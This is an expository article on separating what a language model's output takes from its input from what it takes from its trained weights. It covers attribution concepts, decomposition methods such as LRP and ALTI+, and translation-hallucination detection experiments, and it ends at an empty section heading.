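# Telling what a model added from what its input supplied: methods, evidence and use in auditing

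## What it means for content to come from the input or from the model

A language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting one word after another. When it translates, transcribes speech, summarises a document or answers a question, its output draws on both the input and what the model learned in training. Methods for telling the two apart come mostly from research on machine translation, where systems sometimes produced fluent sentences unrelated to the source text. The same methods interest anyone who audits a general-purpose assistant and finds claims or advice in its output that nobody asked for. Whether they help depends partly on what it means for content to "come from" the input or the model, and researchers have used the phrase for at least three different relations.

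### Writing one word at a time

Models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The difference seldom matters for attribution, so "word" can stand for both. At each step the network computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The words already written form the prefix, and the prefix feeds into every later prediction. For a translation model, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, describe each step as the computation of

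p(next word | source, prefix),

the probability of the next word given the source sentence and the part of the translation that already exists.

This notation leaves out a third ingredient, the model's weights. These are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed while the model is in use. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) include them in a similar formula in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* by attaching a small θ to the p. The weights hold facts as well as the model's grammar and vocabulary. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) uses the usual name, parametric knowledge, for what a model acquires during training and encodes in its weights.

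Source and prefix can reach the network in two ways. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that the original transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, had an encoder that turned each source word into a list of numbers reflecting its context, and a decoder that then generated the output from left to right. At each layer, the decoder combined the encoder's finished representation of the source with its own representation of the prefix. Because the two arrive by separate routes, a researcher can follow or cut one and leave the other alone.

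A decoder-only model processes instructions, documents, the sentence to be translated and the words already written as one stream, using the same layers. *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) treats the difference from encoder-decoder models as one of degree, since a decoder-only model still encodes its source, but with the same parameters that it uses for writing. The practical difference for attribution is still considerable, because an encoder-decoder architecture marks where the source ends, while with a decoder-only model somebody has to decide which part of the stream counts as the source. An assistant's stream may also contain a system prompt, earlier turns of conversation and search results.

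Decoder-only models have largely displaced the older design for general purposes, but translation still uses both. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers 1,600 languages, started from general-purpose decoder-only models and built one translator of each kind. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry in all 23 translation directions of WMT, the field's annual competition. It used large language models that generate candidate translations one after another, using a refinement prompt, and then vote on them in pairs. If the refinement prompt includes an earlier attempt, the input contains a draft translation as well as the source, and a word in the final version could have come from either.

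### Support, dependence and training origin

Suppose a passage contains the sentence "Paris is the capital of France". A user supplies the passage, asks for the capital of France, and the model answers "Paris". With the passage in the input, the model gives that word a probability of 0.99. Without the passage, it gives 0.98. (The numbers are invented.)

An input supports an output if it states or implies the output's content. Support depends on what the two texts mean, so a reader can check it by comparing them, without access to the model.

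The answer barely depends on the passage. Dependence is a causal relation, and it holds to the extent that a different input would have made the output different or less probable. Deleting the passage lowers the probability of "Paris" only from 99% to 98%, so the model would almost certainly have given that answer anyway. The effect looks larger in odds, which the passage roughly doubles, from 49:1 to 99:1. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) fits its attribution scores to the logarithm of the odds, so a score can register a change that users would not notice in the answers.

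The figure of 0.98 shows only that the weights and the question together are enough to produce the word. We can't tell from either probability which training documents the model learned the fact from, which is the question of training origin.

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) made the best-known published distinction in this area in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, after noticing that two research communities used the word "attribution" for unrelated techniques. Language-processing researchers used it for finding a source that supports a statement, as a citation does, which the paper calls corroborative attribution. Machine-learning researchers used it for finding the training examples that influenced a prediction, which the paper calls contributive attribution.

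A corroborative test checks whether a candidate source supports a span of output, and returns yes or no. A strict test requires the source to contain the span word for word, while a looser one also accepts a span that paraphrases the source or follows logically from it. The source can be any document, whether or not the model trained on it, and the result doesn't depend on which model produced the span.

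A contributive test compares a model with a counterfactual one, trained on the same data minus one document, to see how they differ on a particular output. One version compares the models' loss, a measure of how badly each predicts the original output. Another compares the meaning of their outputs. In an example from Worledge and colleagues, a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. The document did not contribute if removing it changes the answer to "3,475,000 meters", which means the same thing, but it did contribute if the answer becomes "At least 3,000 kilometers".

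Defined this way, contributive attribution concerns training origin only. In an appendix, Worledge and colleagues suggest a different counterfactual, in which the training is unchanged but the source is removed from the input. Cohen-Wang and colleagues adopted that version and also called it contributive. The term therefore covers both dependence and training origin, which require very different experiments. Testing dependence means rerunning the same model with an altered input, which takes little compute. Testing training origin exactly means training a new model, so researchers mostly rely on approximations, which can disagree. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* reports that methods that score training examples and methods that score individual neurons gave different explanations of the knowledge behind the same prediction.

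### Support without dependence, and the reverse

In the Paris example, the input supports the answer, but the answer hardly depends on it. The opposite happens when a model misreads its input. Suppose a passage reports that a company moved its headquarters from Lyon to Lille in 2019, a user asks where the headquarters are now, and the model answers "Lyon". Suppose also that the probability of "Lyon" is 0.70 with the passage and 0.02 without it, because the model learned nothing about this company in training. The passage then caused the answer even though it contradicts it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use a case like this to argue for contributive methods, since a search for supporting text might return nothing, while deleting sentences one at a time would reveal which one the model misread. They also acknowledge that their method can give a low score to a sentence that fully supports the output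 when the model already learned the fact in training.

The distinction matters in practice for citations. Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search step places documents in the input and the model cites them in its answer. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful only if the cited document was in the input, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. They suspected that models often answer from memory and then cite whichever document matches. To test this, they took short phrases that the model Command R+ had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", and appended them to other documents where they conveyed nothing. The model then cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was random, in 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and in 55% when the model had already cited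 it for something else.

These high rates make it hard to treat a citation as a record of where an answer came from. They are weaker evidence that the answers came from memory, because a model could take its answer from a good document and then cite every other document that contains the same words. The experiment also tested only one model, in compressed form.

Output can also depend on the source indirectly, through the prefix. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that reads about a person born in 1990 and writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." Deleting the source but keeping the first sentence leaves the second about as probable as before, because the prefix still contains the year. But the model would not have written the year without the source. A test that keeps the prefix in place therefore measures only direct dependence.

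### Why the split is not clean

It is hard to say what percentage of a word came from the input and what percentage from the model, partly because the weights process every input. A passage about Paris affects the output only through a network that has learned to read English, so no part of the output comes from the input alone.

It seems more promising to ask the narrower question of how much this passage and the model's stored knowledge of this particular fact each contributed. But the two can interact in more than one way. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, show a news article that mentions only "Mr Juncker" and a machine summary that calls him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The first name depended on both, because the article gave the model a reason to write about Juncker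 and stored knowledge supplied "Jean-Claude". The table compares this case with the Paris example, again using invented probabilities, and includes a hypothetical twin model that never learned the fact but is otherwise the same.

| Probability of the word | "Paris" | "Jean-Claude" |
|---|---|---|
| Passage and stored fact | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Stored fact only | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Passage only | 0.97 | 0.01 |
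| Neither | 0.02 | 0.01 |

For "Paris", removing the passage causes a loss of 0.01 and removing the stored fact causes a loss of 0.02, while removing both causes a loss of 0.97. Almost all of the loss appears only when both are removed, because each can substitute for the other. For "Jean-Claude", removing either one or both causes the same loss of 0.89, so the separate losses add up to twice the total. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, can still divide the effect by averaging what each ingredient adds over the possible orders of adding them. The split is almost even in both cases, 0.48 and 0.49 for "Paris" and 0.445 each for "Jean-Claude", so it doesn't show that either ingredient was enough for "Paris" while both were necessary for "Jean-Claude".

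The overlap in the Paris column also makes scores harder to interpret. Trinh and colleagues point out that a passage may score near zero because it is irrelevant or because the weights already contain its information. Later experiments therefore plant the knowledge deliberately.

Methods built for translation can also be misread. Voita and colleagues divide each prediction between the source and the prefix, in shares that add up to one. The weights get no share because both contributions pass through them. The source can therefore have a large share even when the model relies heavily on stored knowledge, and a large prefix share doesn't mean that training contributed a lot.

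### Hallucination, and why research began with translation

The word "hallucination" came to text generation from computer vision, where it once referred favourably to filling in plausible detail that a blurred image lacks. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard definition for text generation as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". It distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which the source neither confirms nor refutes. Given a Chinese sentence meaning "Michael went to the bookstore on Thursday", the translation "Jerry didn't go to the bookstore" is intrinsic, and "Michael happily went to the bookstore with his friend" is extrinsic.

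A hallucination in this sense may be true. Cao and colleagues checked 2,838 names, dates and other entities in 800 machine-written news summaries. The articles did not support 862 of them, not counting another 55 that misrepresented something in the text. According to outside sources, 441 of the 862 were correct. The other 421 were false or impossible to confirm.

Researchers have since come to use "hallucination" in different senses. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and, when asked for the address, replies that Holmes is fictional and has none. A summarisation researcher might call this reply a hallucination, while a researcher on general question answering might not. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) counts inconsistency with the training data,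 as well as with the input, as hallucination, and separates both from factual error. By this definition, a model whose training ended in 2023 does not hallucinate when it says the latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo, although the answer is out of date.

The older, source-based definition of hallucination is the most useful for tracing where content came from. It covers any output content that the source does not support, whether or not that content is true. A hallucination is detached when most or all of the output is unrelated to the source. Studies differ on where to draw the line between hallucination and ordinary error. In *HalOmi*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) told annotators to call a word a mistranslation if they could find any semantic connection or reasonable theory linking it to a source word, and a hallucination only if they could not. Under that rule, "Lyon" for "Lille"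 would be a mistranslation, while Ji and colleagues would class it as an intrinsic hallucination. Voita and colleagues note that researchers usually blame hallucinations on too strong an influence of the prefix, but judging whether the source supports the content cannot establish that cause.

Translation suited this research because the source determines what the output should say more fully than in most tasks. Summarization allows more latitude. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) describes a summary that correctly dates a London mayoral election to 2016 although the article never gives the year, and finds no consensus on whether such additions are acceptable. In a translation, the added year would normally be an error even if it were accurate, and a bilingual reader could spot it without looking anything up. The encoder-decoder design also helped, because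 it kept the source separate from the prefix. Even in translation, though, the source can leave some details open. Turkish has one pronoun for "he" and "she", so a translator into English must sometimes supply the gender.

According to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), the division of hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic presupposes a single explicit input. General-purpose assistants often lack one. When a user asks a question without supplying a source, there may be nothing to compare the answer with, and Bang and colleagues observe that the text that would confirm the answer could be anywhere in the training data.

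## Dividing a prediction into shares of the source and of earlier output

Before a translation model computes probabilities, it gives every word in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. The word with the highest logit is the most probable. Decomposition methods start from that logit, or from the vector that produces it, and trace it back through the network to give each source word and each word of the prefix a share. The shares of the source words add up to the source contribution. The two main decomposition methods in translation are layer-wise relevance propagation and ALTI+, and *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) covers both.

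### Why attention weights are not shares

A transformer already computes numbers that look like shares, called attention weights. Each word position holds a vector, which is a list of numbers, and attention moves information between positions. To update one position, the network assigns an attention weight to each position it can read from, and these weights add up to one. It then transforms the vectors at those positions and adds them up in proportion to the weights. The network computes attention weights afresh for every sentence, unlike the trained weights that store its knowledge. In the decoder, self-attention reads from the prefix and cross-attention reads from the encoded source.

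Cross-attention weights can't show how much of a prediction comes from the source and how much from the prefix, because they sum to one over the source words alone, even when the source has little influence. The prefix contributes through the residual connection, which adds the position's existing vector to the output of cross-attention.

A large attention weight also means little if the vector it multiplies is close to zero, as is often the case for the marker at the end of the source sentence. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, found that this marker attracted large attention weights while contributing almost nothing. In almost every layer, its weight rose and fell with the share that came through the residual connection. The model therefore seems to skip the source by attending heavily to the end marker, so a prediction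 can depend mostly on the prefix even though the cross-attention weights still add up to one.

Attention weights are also harder to interpret after the first layer, because the vector at each position then blends several words and a weight on that position applies to the whole blend. In the German-English model that Ferrando and colleagues studied, only 41% of the encoder's final vector at a position came from the word at that position, by their own measure. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) adds that the other components of a layer can also change the mixture considerably.

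Ferrando and colleagues also compared raw attention with their own contribution scores on 508 sentence pairs in which people had marked the corresponding words. The alignment error rate was 47.7 for raw attention and 38.8 for their scores. They acknowledge that this is only indirect evidence, because a faithful account of what a model did can differ from a human alignment.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

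Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, developed this method to show which pixels led an image classifier to its answer. It treats the output score f as a quantity of "relevance" and hands it back one layer at a time. The conservation principle requires the total to stay the same throughout:

f = Σ R(top layer) = … = Σ R(input layer)

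Each neuron j divides its relevance Rⱼ among the neurons that fed it. During the prediction, neuron i passed it the amount zᵢⱼ, which is the activation of i multiplied by the strength of the connection. The alpha-beta rule treats positive and negative amounts separately:

R(i←j) = Rⱼ × (α × zᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺ + β × zᵢⱼ⁻ / zⱼ⁻), with α + β = 1

Here zᵢⱼ⁺ is the amount if it is positive and zero otherwise, and zⱼ⁺ is the total of all positive amounts that reached j. The terms zᵢⱼ⁻ and zⱼ⁻ are defined the same way for negative amounts. Voita and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 0, which ignores negative amounts and ensures that no share falls below zero.

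Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 1 and received 3, 1 and −2 from three inputs. With α = 1, the inputs get 0.75, 0.25 and 0. With α = β = ½, they get 0.375, 0.125 and 0.5. A simpler rule divides each amount by the overall total of 2, which gives 1.5, 0.5 and −1. In each case, the shares add up to 1.

The alpha-beta rule assumes that a neuron adds up separate amounts from its inputs. Some parts of a transformer work differently. The softmax operation, which turns raw attention scores into weights that add up to one, makes each weight depend on all the scores at once. Layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard spread, has the same difficulty. Voita and colleagues replace such an operation f with a straight-line approximation, a first-order Taylor expansion with the zero vector as its reference point. An input xᵢ, one of n, is then credited with

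zᵢⱼ = f(0)/n + xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ,

which is an equal part of the operation's value at zero plus the input multiplied by the slope. The alpha-beta rule divides relevance according to these amounts as before. Residual connections get the same treatment.

In an encoder-decoder, relevance starts at the highest logit and moves down through the decoder. At every decoder layer some of it leaks through cross-attention into the encoder, and the rest continues towards the prefix. The leaked part then travels down through the encoder to the source words. Voita and colleagues set the total to 1, so that at every step t

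Rₜ(source) + Rₜ(prefix) = 1.

When the model predicts its first word, there is no earlier output, so the source share is 1 by construction, whatever happens inside the network.

### ALTI and ALTI+

ALTI stands for Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, designed it for models that consist of an encoder only. It relies on the fact that, if one takes the attention weights as given, the output of an attention block at position i is a plain sum:

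yᵢ = Tᵢ(x₁) + Tᵢ(x₂) + … + bias

Each Tᵢ(xⱼ) is the vector from position j after attention and normalisation have transformed it. When j = i, Tᵢ(xⱼ) also includes the residual connection. The bias is a learned constant that the network adds regardless of the input.

A transformed vector contributes more the closer it lies to the sum. ALTI measures closeness by Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates, written ‖ ‖₁:

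dᵢⱼ = ‖yᵢ − Tᵢ(xⱼ)‖₁

cᵢⱼ = max(0, ‖yᵢ‖₁ − dᵢⱼ) / Σₖ max(0, ‖yᵢ‖₁ − dᵢₖ)

For example, let the output (4, 2) be the sum of (4, 1), (1, 1) and (−1, 0). The output has a length of 6, and the three vectors are at distances of 1, 4 and 7 from it. Subtracting each distance from 6 gives 5, 2 and −1. The negative value is set to zero, so the contributions are 5/7, 2/7 and 0. Ferrando and colleagues preferred this distance to the Euclidean one because a few coordinates in these models have very large values, and squaring would let them dominate.

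The contributions within a layer form a matrix C with one row for each output position, and each row adds up to one. Multiplying the matrices of successive layers, R = Cᴸ × … × C¹, gives the contribution of each input word to each final vector. This multiplies the contributions along each route through the network and adds up the results. An earlier method, attention rollout, did this with raw attention weights and assumed that attention and the residual connection always contribute equally, whereas ALTI measures their balance in every layer.

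ALTI+ extends the method to the decoder. The output of a cross-attention block is a sum of transformed encoder vectors and a residual vector, which carries everything that comes from the decoder's own side. ALTI+ computes the contribution of each, then divides the residual's part among the prefix positions according to the self-attention contributions. The source share builds up from the bottom layer:

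source share after layer l = direct source contribution in layer l + (contribution of the decoder's own vectors in layer l × their source share after layer l − 1)

The second term accounts for source information that the decoder's vectors already contain from the layers below. If the prefix has several words, this term is a sum over their positions.

### A worked example

A model translating the French phrase "chat noir" has written "black" and is about to write "cat". Its encoder and decoder have two layers each. The contributions are invented, and the example leaves out the marker that starts every translation.

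In the first encoder layer, the position of "chat" takes 0.8 from "chat" and 0.2 from "noir", while the position of "noir" takes 0.3 from "chat" and 0.7 from "noir". In the second layer, the position of "chat" takes 0.9 from the first-layer vector at "chat" and 0.1 from the one at "noir", while the position of "noir" takes 0.2 and 0.8. The share of the final vector at "chat" that comes from the word "chat" is therefore 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75, and the share from "noir" is 0.25. The same calculation for the final vector at "noir" gives 0.40 from "chat" and 0.60 from "noir".

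The decoder's contributions are these:

| | Encoder vector at "chat" | Encoder vector at "noir" | Decoder vector at "black" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Layer 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

After layer 1, "chat" has a share of 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.265 and "noir" has a share of 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.135. The total source share is 0.40, and "black" has the remaining 0.60.

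Layer 2 takes half of its result from that decoder vector, which passes on 0.1325 for "chat", 0.0675 for "noir" and 0.30 for "black". The direct contributions add 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.34 for "chat" and 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.16 for "noir". The final shares are 0.4725 for "chat", 0.2275 for "noir" and 0.30 for "black", so the source contribution is 0.4725 + 0.2275 = 0.70.

Using the top layer alone would have given a source share of 0.50, because it misses the source information that entered one layer earlier. Mixing in the encoder affects only the split between "chat" and "noir", since each encoder row adds up to one. The 0.30 for "black" counts entirely as prefix, although the model presumably produced "black" because "noir" was in the source. Neither ALTI+ nor relevance propagation traces a prefix word back to the step that produced it.

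### The missing share for the weights

Both methods assign the whole total to words, so the bias terms come closest to a share for the model itself. In relevance propagation, these terms absorb some relevance that belongs to no input, and Bach and colleagues suggest spreading it over the inputs if necessary. ALTI+ drops the bias terms and skips the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately after attention has mixed information between positions. Skipping these layers is a serious omission for studying stored knowledge, because *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that language models store facts in them. Relevance propagation includes the feed-forward layers but credits their contribution to the words that activated them. Some later decompositions of general-purpose models give such components their own share.

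The news summary expanded "Mr Juncker" to "Jean-Claude Juncker", although the article did not contain "Jean-Claude". If that name had been the first word of the summary, Voita and colleagues' method would have put the source share at 100%. ALTI+ treats the start marker as part of the prefix, so its source share for a first word can be lower, but the marker's share doesn't measure stored knowledge either.

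A high prefix share is therefore only a stand-in for the model's prior, which is what the model would tend to write without the source. Treating it as one is reasonable when a long, fluent passage takes almost nothing from the source. It is a weak indicator for single words, because a high prefix share is often harmless there. In a Spanish-English example from Ferrando and colleagues, "Williams" relied on the preceding "Mr." and "for" relied on "thanks".

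A high source share doesn't show that a translation is right either, because a misreading also depends on the source. ALTI+ can't distinguish a correct "cat" from a misreading such as "dog", because it traces contributions only as far as the decoder's final vector, and the model computes the logits of both words from that vector.

### How much depends on the rule

Bach and colleagues warned that conservation does not guarantee that a decomposition is unique or meaningful. Voita and colleagues tried α = β = ½ but rejected it by eye, because the patterns in the heatmaps did not seem reasonable. The rule they kept, with α = 1 and β = 0, has a known weakness. It passes relevance through a series of matrices without negative entries, and Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, proved that, under fairly general conditions, the product of such matrices approaches one that gives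 the same pattern whatever the input. In an image classifier, the heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same picture were almost identical. They tested only image classifiers, so it is unclear how far this affects the source share in a six-layer translation model.

Conservation doesn't strictly hold in this setting. According to Achtibat and colleagues, the rules of Voita and colleagues break it where attention multiplies two matrices, and can become numerically unstable at the softmax. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, note that this variant restores the total by rescaling the relevance afterwards. The shares then add up to one partly because of the rescaling, so their sum isn't evidence that the division is correct. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, also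 point out that earlier rules gave no relevance to the word-order information that transformers add to their inputs, which by itself violates conservation.

For the split between source and prefix, the treatment of attention weights may matter most. In cross-attention, the decoder's side helps determine how much weight each source word gets, and the source supplies the content that is weighted. ALTI+ treats the attention weights as fixed, so it credits the prefix for what it passes through the residual connection but not for directing attention to "chat" instead of "noir". *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) does the same in a version of relevance propagation, to fix a failure to conserve relevance in attention. AttnLRP instead divides the relevance of each product equally between its two factors, so some of it flows back to whatever set the weights. The Taylor step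 of Voita and colleagues also sends relevance through the softmax. It is hard to see what fact about the network would show which division is correct.

One can at least test such methods where the right answer is known. Arras and colleagues used sentences in which a language model had to choose between a singular and a plural verb, and checked how highly each method ranked the verb's subject. A score of 1 means the subject always ranked first. On the small version of GPT-2, ALTI-Logit, a descendant of ALTI, scored 0.81 and AttnLRP 0.63. On a Llama 3.2 model with a billion parameters, ALTI-Logit scored 0.62 and AttnLRP 0.81. Arras and colleagues could not explain the reversal. They left out the LRP variant that Voita and colleagues had used, because of its problems with conservation and stability.

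### How the source share changes

Voita and colleagues looked only at average shares and made no claims about absolute percentages. Their blog post, *Source and Target Contributions to NMT Predictions* (2020), explains that relevance propagation can be inaccurate for individual predictions. Each average covered 1,000 sentence pairs with the same source length and the same target length, for example 20 and 23 tokens, so that every position was comparable. ALTI+, by contrast, was meant for individual predictions, and researchers later used its source contribution as a score for detecting hallucinations.

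In an English-French model trained on a million sentence pairs, Voita and colleagues found that the source share fell as the translation went on, and dropped sharply at the final token, which ends the sentence. They attribute the decline to the growing prefix, which leaves less doubt about which source words to use next and gives the model more text to stay consistent with. The share starts at 100% by construction, so the first drop is unavoidable, but the method does not require it to keep falling. They saw the same patterns in sentences of other lengths.

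They also measured which source positions mattered most to the translation as a whole, and the end marker ranked first by a clear margin. In the ALTI+ results, by contrast, the end marker contributes almost nothing. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because they come from different language pairs and the ALTI+ result concerns the cross-attention block, not the whole network. But they suggest quite different views of what the model was using.

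Voita and colleagues then compared models trained on 1, 2.5, 5, 10, 20 and 30 million sentence pairs. In general, models trained on more data had a higher source share throughout the sentence and concentrated the source contribution on fewer words. Both patterns appeared whether the prefix came from a human translation or from the model's own. Training length also differed, from about 57,000 batches for the model with the least data to about 600,000 for those with 5 million pairs or more. Longer training might therefore explain part of the gap between the model with the least data and the rest, but not the differences among the four with the most.

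As the million-pair model trained, the source share first fell, then rose, and then changed very little. Most of the change came early, and after about 20,000 batches the model already relied on nearly the same words as it did at the end of training.

Results from ALTI+ suggest that the number of sentence pairs is only part of the explanation. Ferrando and colleagues examined M2M, which translates between any two of 100 languages, on pairs that included Zulu and Xhosa. Each of these two languages has fewer than a million sentence pairs, compared with more than 100 million for French or Spanish. The source share was much lower when M2M translated from English into Zulu or Xhosa than in the opposite direction. The same sentence pairs can serve for both directions, so their number alone can't account for the difference. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that a prefix in a language the model has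 seldom seen acts like a disturbance and makes the model more likely to stop relying on the source.

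## Experiments that make translation models ignore their source

A translation model trained on plenty of data rarely writes something unrelated to its source. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues, 2023) cites reported rates of about 0.02%, or two sentences in ten thousand. Early researchers therefore induced hallucinations by tampering with either the source or the prefix. The two approaches gave opposite results for the source contribution.

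### Inserting a word into the source

In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2018, usually cited as Lee et al.), Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues applied the word "hallucination" to translations "completely untethered from the source material". They inserted a word into a sentence that a model translated well, ran the model again and checked whether the new translation had anything in common with the old one. Many common designs of the time were vulnerable.

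The check uses BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 (or 0 to 100) for how many words and short phrases two texts share. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) use an adjusted version of BLEU. They require the original translation to score above 0.09 against a human reference and the new translation to score below 0.01 against the original one. They inserted words only at the start of the sentence, which the 2018 experiments had found to be the most reliable trigger. They found that sentences the model had memorised in training were especially likely to fail.

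A low score shows only that the two translations share few words. Guerreiro and colleagues note that such a test doesn't directly check whether a translation is detached from its source. When they ran a similar test on ChatGPT in 2023, the failures were often translations into the wrong language or failed attempts to translate, such as a reply that an English sentence could not be translated into Vietnamese.

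### Forcing a random beginning

Voita and colleagues gave their English-French model, trained on a million sentence pairs, a source sentence and a prefix taken from the start of an unrelated French sentence, as if the model had already written it. According to relevance propagation, a single random word caused a large drop in the source share, and the share at every position was lower than with a prefix from a genuine translation. The remaining source contribution was spread widely over the source words, to about the same degree at every step.

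Voita and colleagues concluded that the model tends to fall into a "hallucination mode", in which it ignores the source and continues the text. They inferred this from the fall in the source share and did not examine what the model then wrote.

The result fits an existing explanation called exposure bias. In training, the prefix is always a correct translation, so the model gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes. Wang and Sennrich, in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, had found that this contributes to hallucinations on unfamiliar kinds of text. They reduced the problem with minimum risk training, which scores the model's own complete translations. When Voita and colleagues gave several models random prefixes, the one trained this way kept the highest source share. Replacing 10% of the words in the training prefixes with random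 ones also raised the source share, while doing the same to the source sentences lowered it.

Ferrando and colleagues came closer to producing a real hallucination because they let the model finish the translation. They added the marker for an unknown word to the prefix of their German-English model and kept the cases where BLEU was at least 20 out of 100 without the marker and at most 3 with it. According to ALTI+, the model largely ignored the source in these cases. By then it seemed natural to expect that the source contributes little whenever a model hallucinates.

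### Three hypotheses and 2,200 failures

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) tested this low source contribution hypothesis and two others in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*. The local hypothesis, which they credit to Agarwal and colleagues, holds that a hallucinating model relies on a small subset of source words throughout its output. The static hypothesis holds that the distribution of source contributions barely changes from one output word to the next, whether it covers few source words or many.

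They trained an English-Chinese model on 18 million sentence pairs. They took 50,000 training pairs and damaged the English sentences by deleting random characters, capitalising the first letter of random words, or inserting a random word at the start. The first two changes each had a probability of 0.1.

Three overlap thresholds then defined a hallucination. The translation of the undamaged sentence had to score above 0.3 BLEU against the human reference, which showed that the model could translate it. The translation of the damaged sentence had to score below 0.03 against that earlier translation, and below 0.5 against the damaged English sentence to exclude copying. Misspelling yielded 623 pairs of good and hallucinated translations, title-casing 270 and insertion 1,307. In one pair, the source was about a Republican group that would not hold an election. After several words lost a letter,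 the model wrote a Chinese sentence about administrators' right to delete comments.

The source share was about 0.1 higher in the hallucinations. Xu and colleagues call the difference slight, but it is in the opposite direction from what the hypothesis predicts. They used the same relevance rules as Voita and colleagues, so the method can't explain the disagreement. The extra contribution didn't come from the uninformative end marker, which supplied 11.2% of the source contribution in good translations and 10.8% in hallucinations.

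The results fit the local hypothesis better. In hallucinations, fewer source words made a large average contribution, and those words tended to come near the start of the sentence even when the damage was elsewhere. However, Xu and colleagues defined a large contribution using the threshold that gave the biggest difference, which probably exaggerates the effect.

Static contributions marked the hallucinations most clearly. Xu and colleagues measured them by calculating the cosine similarity between the source contributions of neighbouring stretches of output, each one to three words long. The similarity is 1 if both stretches draw on the source words in the same proportions and 0 if they draw on entirely different ones. Suppose a source and its translation have four words each. In a correct translation, each output word might take 85% of its source contribution from a different source word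 and 5% from each of the others, which gives neighbouring words a similarity of 0.12. In a hallucination, every output word might take 40% from each of the first two source words and 10% from each of the others, which gives a similarity of 1.

Among the real hallucinations, fluent ones scored 2.16 standard deviations above the good translations, and repetitive ones scored 3.16 above. Using raw attention weights instead of relevance reversed the difference for fluent hallucinations. The measure depends on proportions, not on the total source share, so a model can draw heavily on the source and still look static if it keeps using the same source words instead of moving through the sentence.

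### The detector on natural translations

Xu and colleagues next built a detector with fewer than 400 parameters and trained it on about 1,000 examples they had made by damaging sources. Its inputs were the similarity scores and the relative contributions of the first and last few source words. They tested it on undamaged TED talks for English-Chinese and undamaged European Union legislation for German-English, kinds of text the translation models had not trained on. Three bilingual annotators judged 408 English-Chinese and 423 German-English translations, and the final labels included 111 and 189 detached hallucinations, respectively. These proportions are far above normal because the researchers had picked many translations with poor automatic scores.

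The reported AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random hallucination above a random acceptable translation. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Detector | English-Chinese | German-English |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation | 0.965 | 0.914 |
| The same, without similarity scores | 0.800 | 0.766 |
| Attention weights, same inputs | 0.686 | 0.701 |
| Large language model trained on artificial errors | 0.933 | 0.456 |
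| Translation model's own probability | 0.498 | 0.377 |

A pattern found in damaged sentences therefore carried over to natural ones, and much of the success came from the similarity scores. In a more realistic trial, Xu and colleagues translated 10,000 English news sentences into Chinese and read the 20 outputs that the detector rated most suspicious. Nine were hallucinations. When they also required agreement with LASER, a separate model that compares the meanings of sentences across languages, far fewer translations were flagged, but 89% of those were hallucinations.

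The detector's inputs didn't include the total source share, because the calculation divides it out. The detector's success on natural translations supports the static hypothesis but doesn't show whether natural hallucinations have a high or low source share.

### Narrow or spread-out contributions

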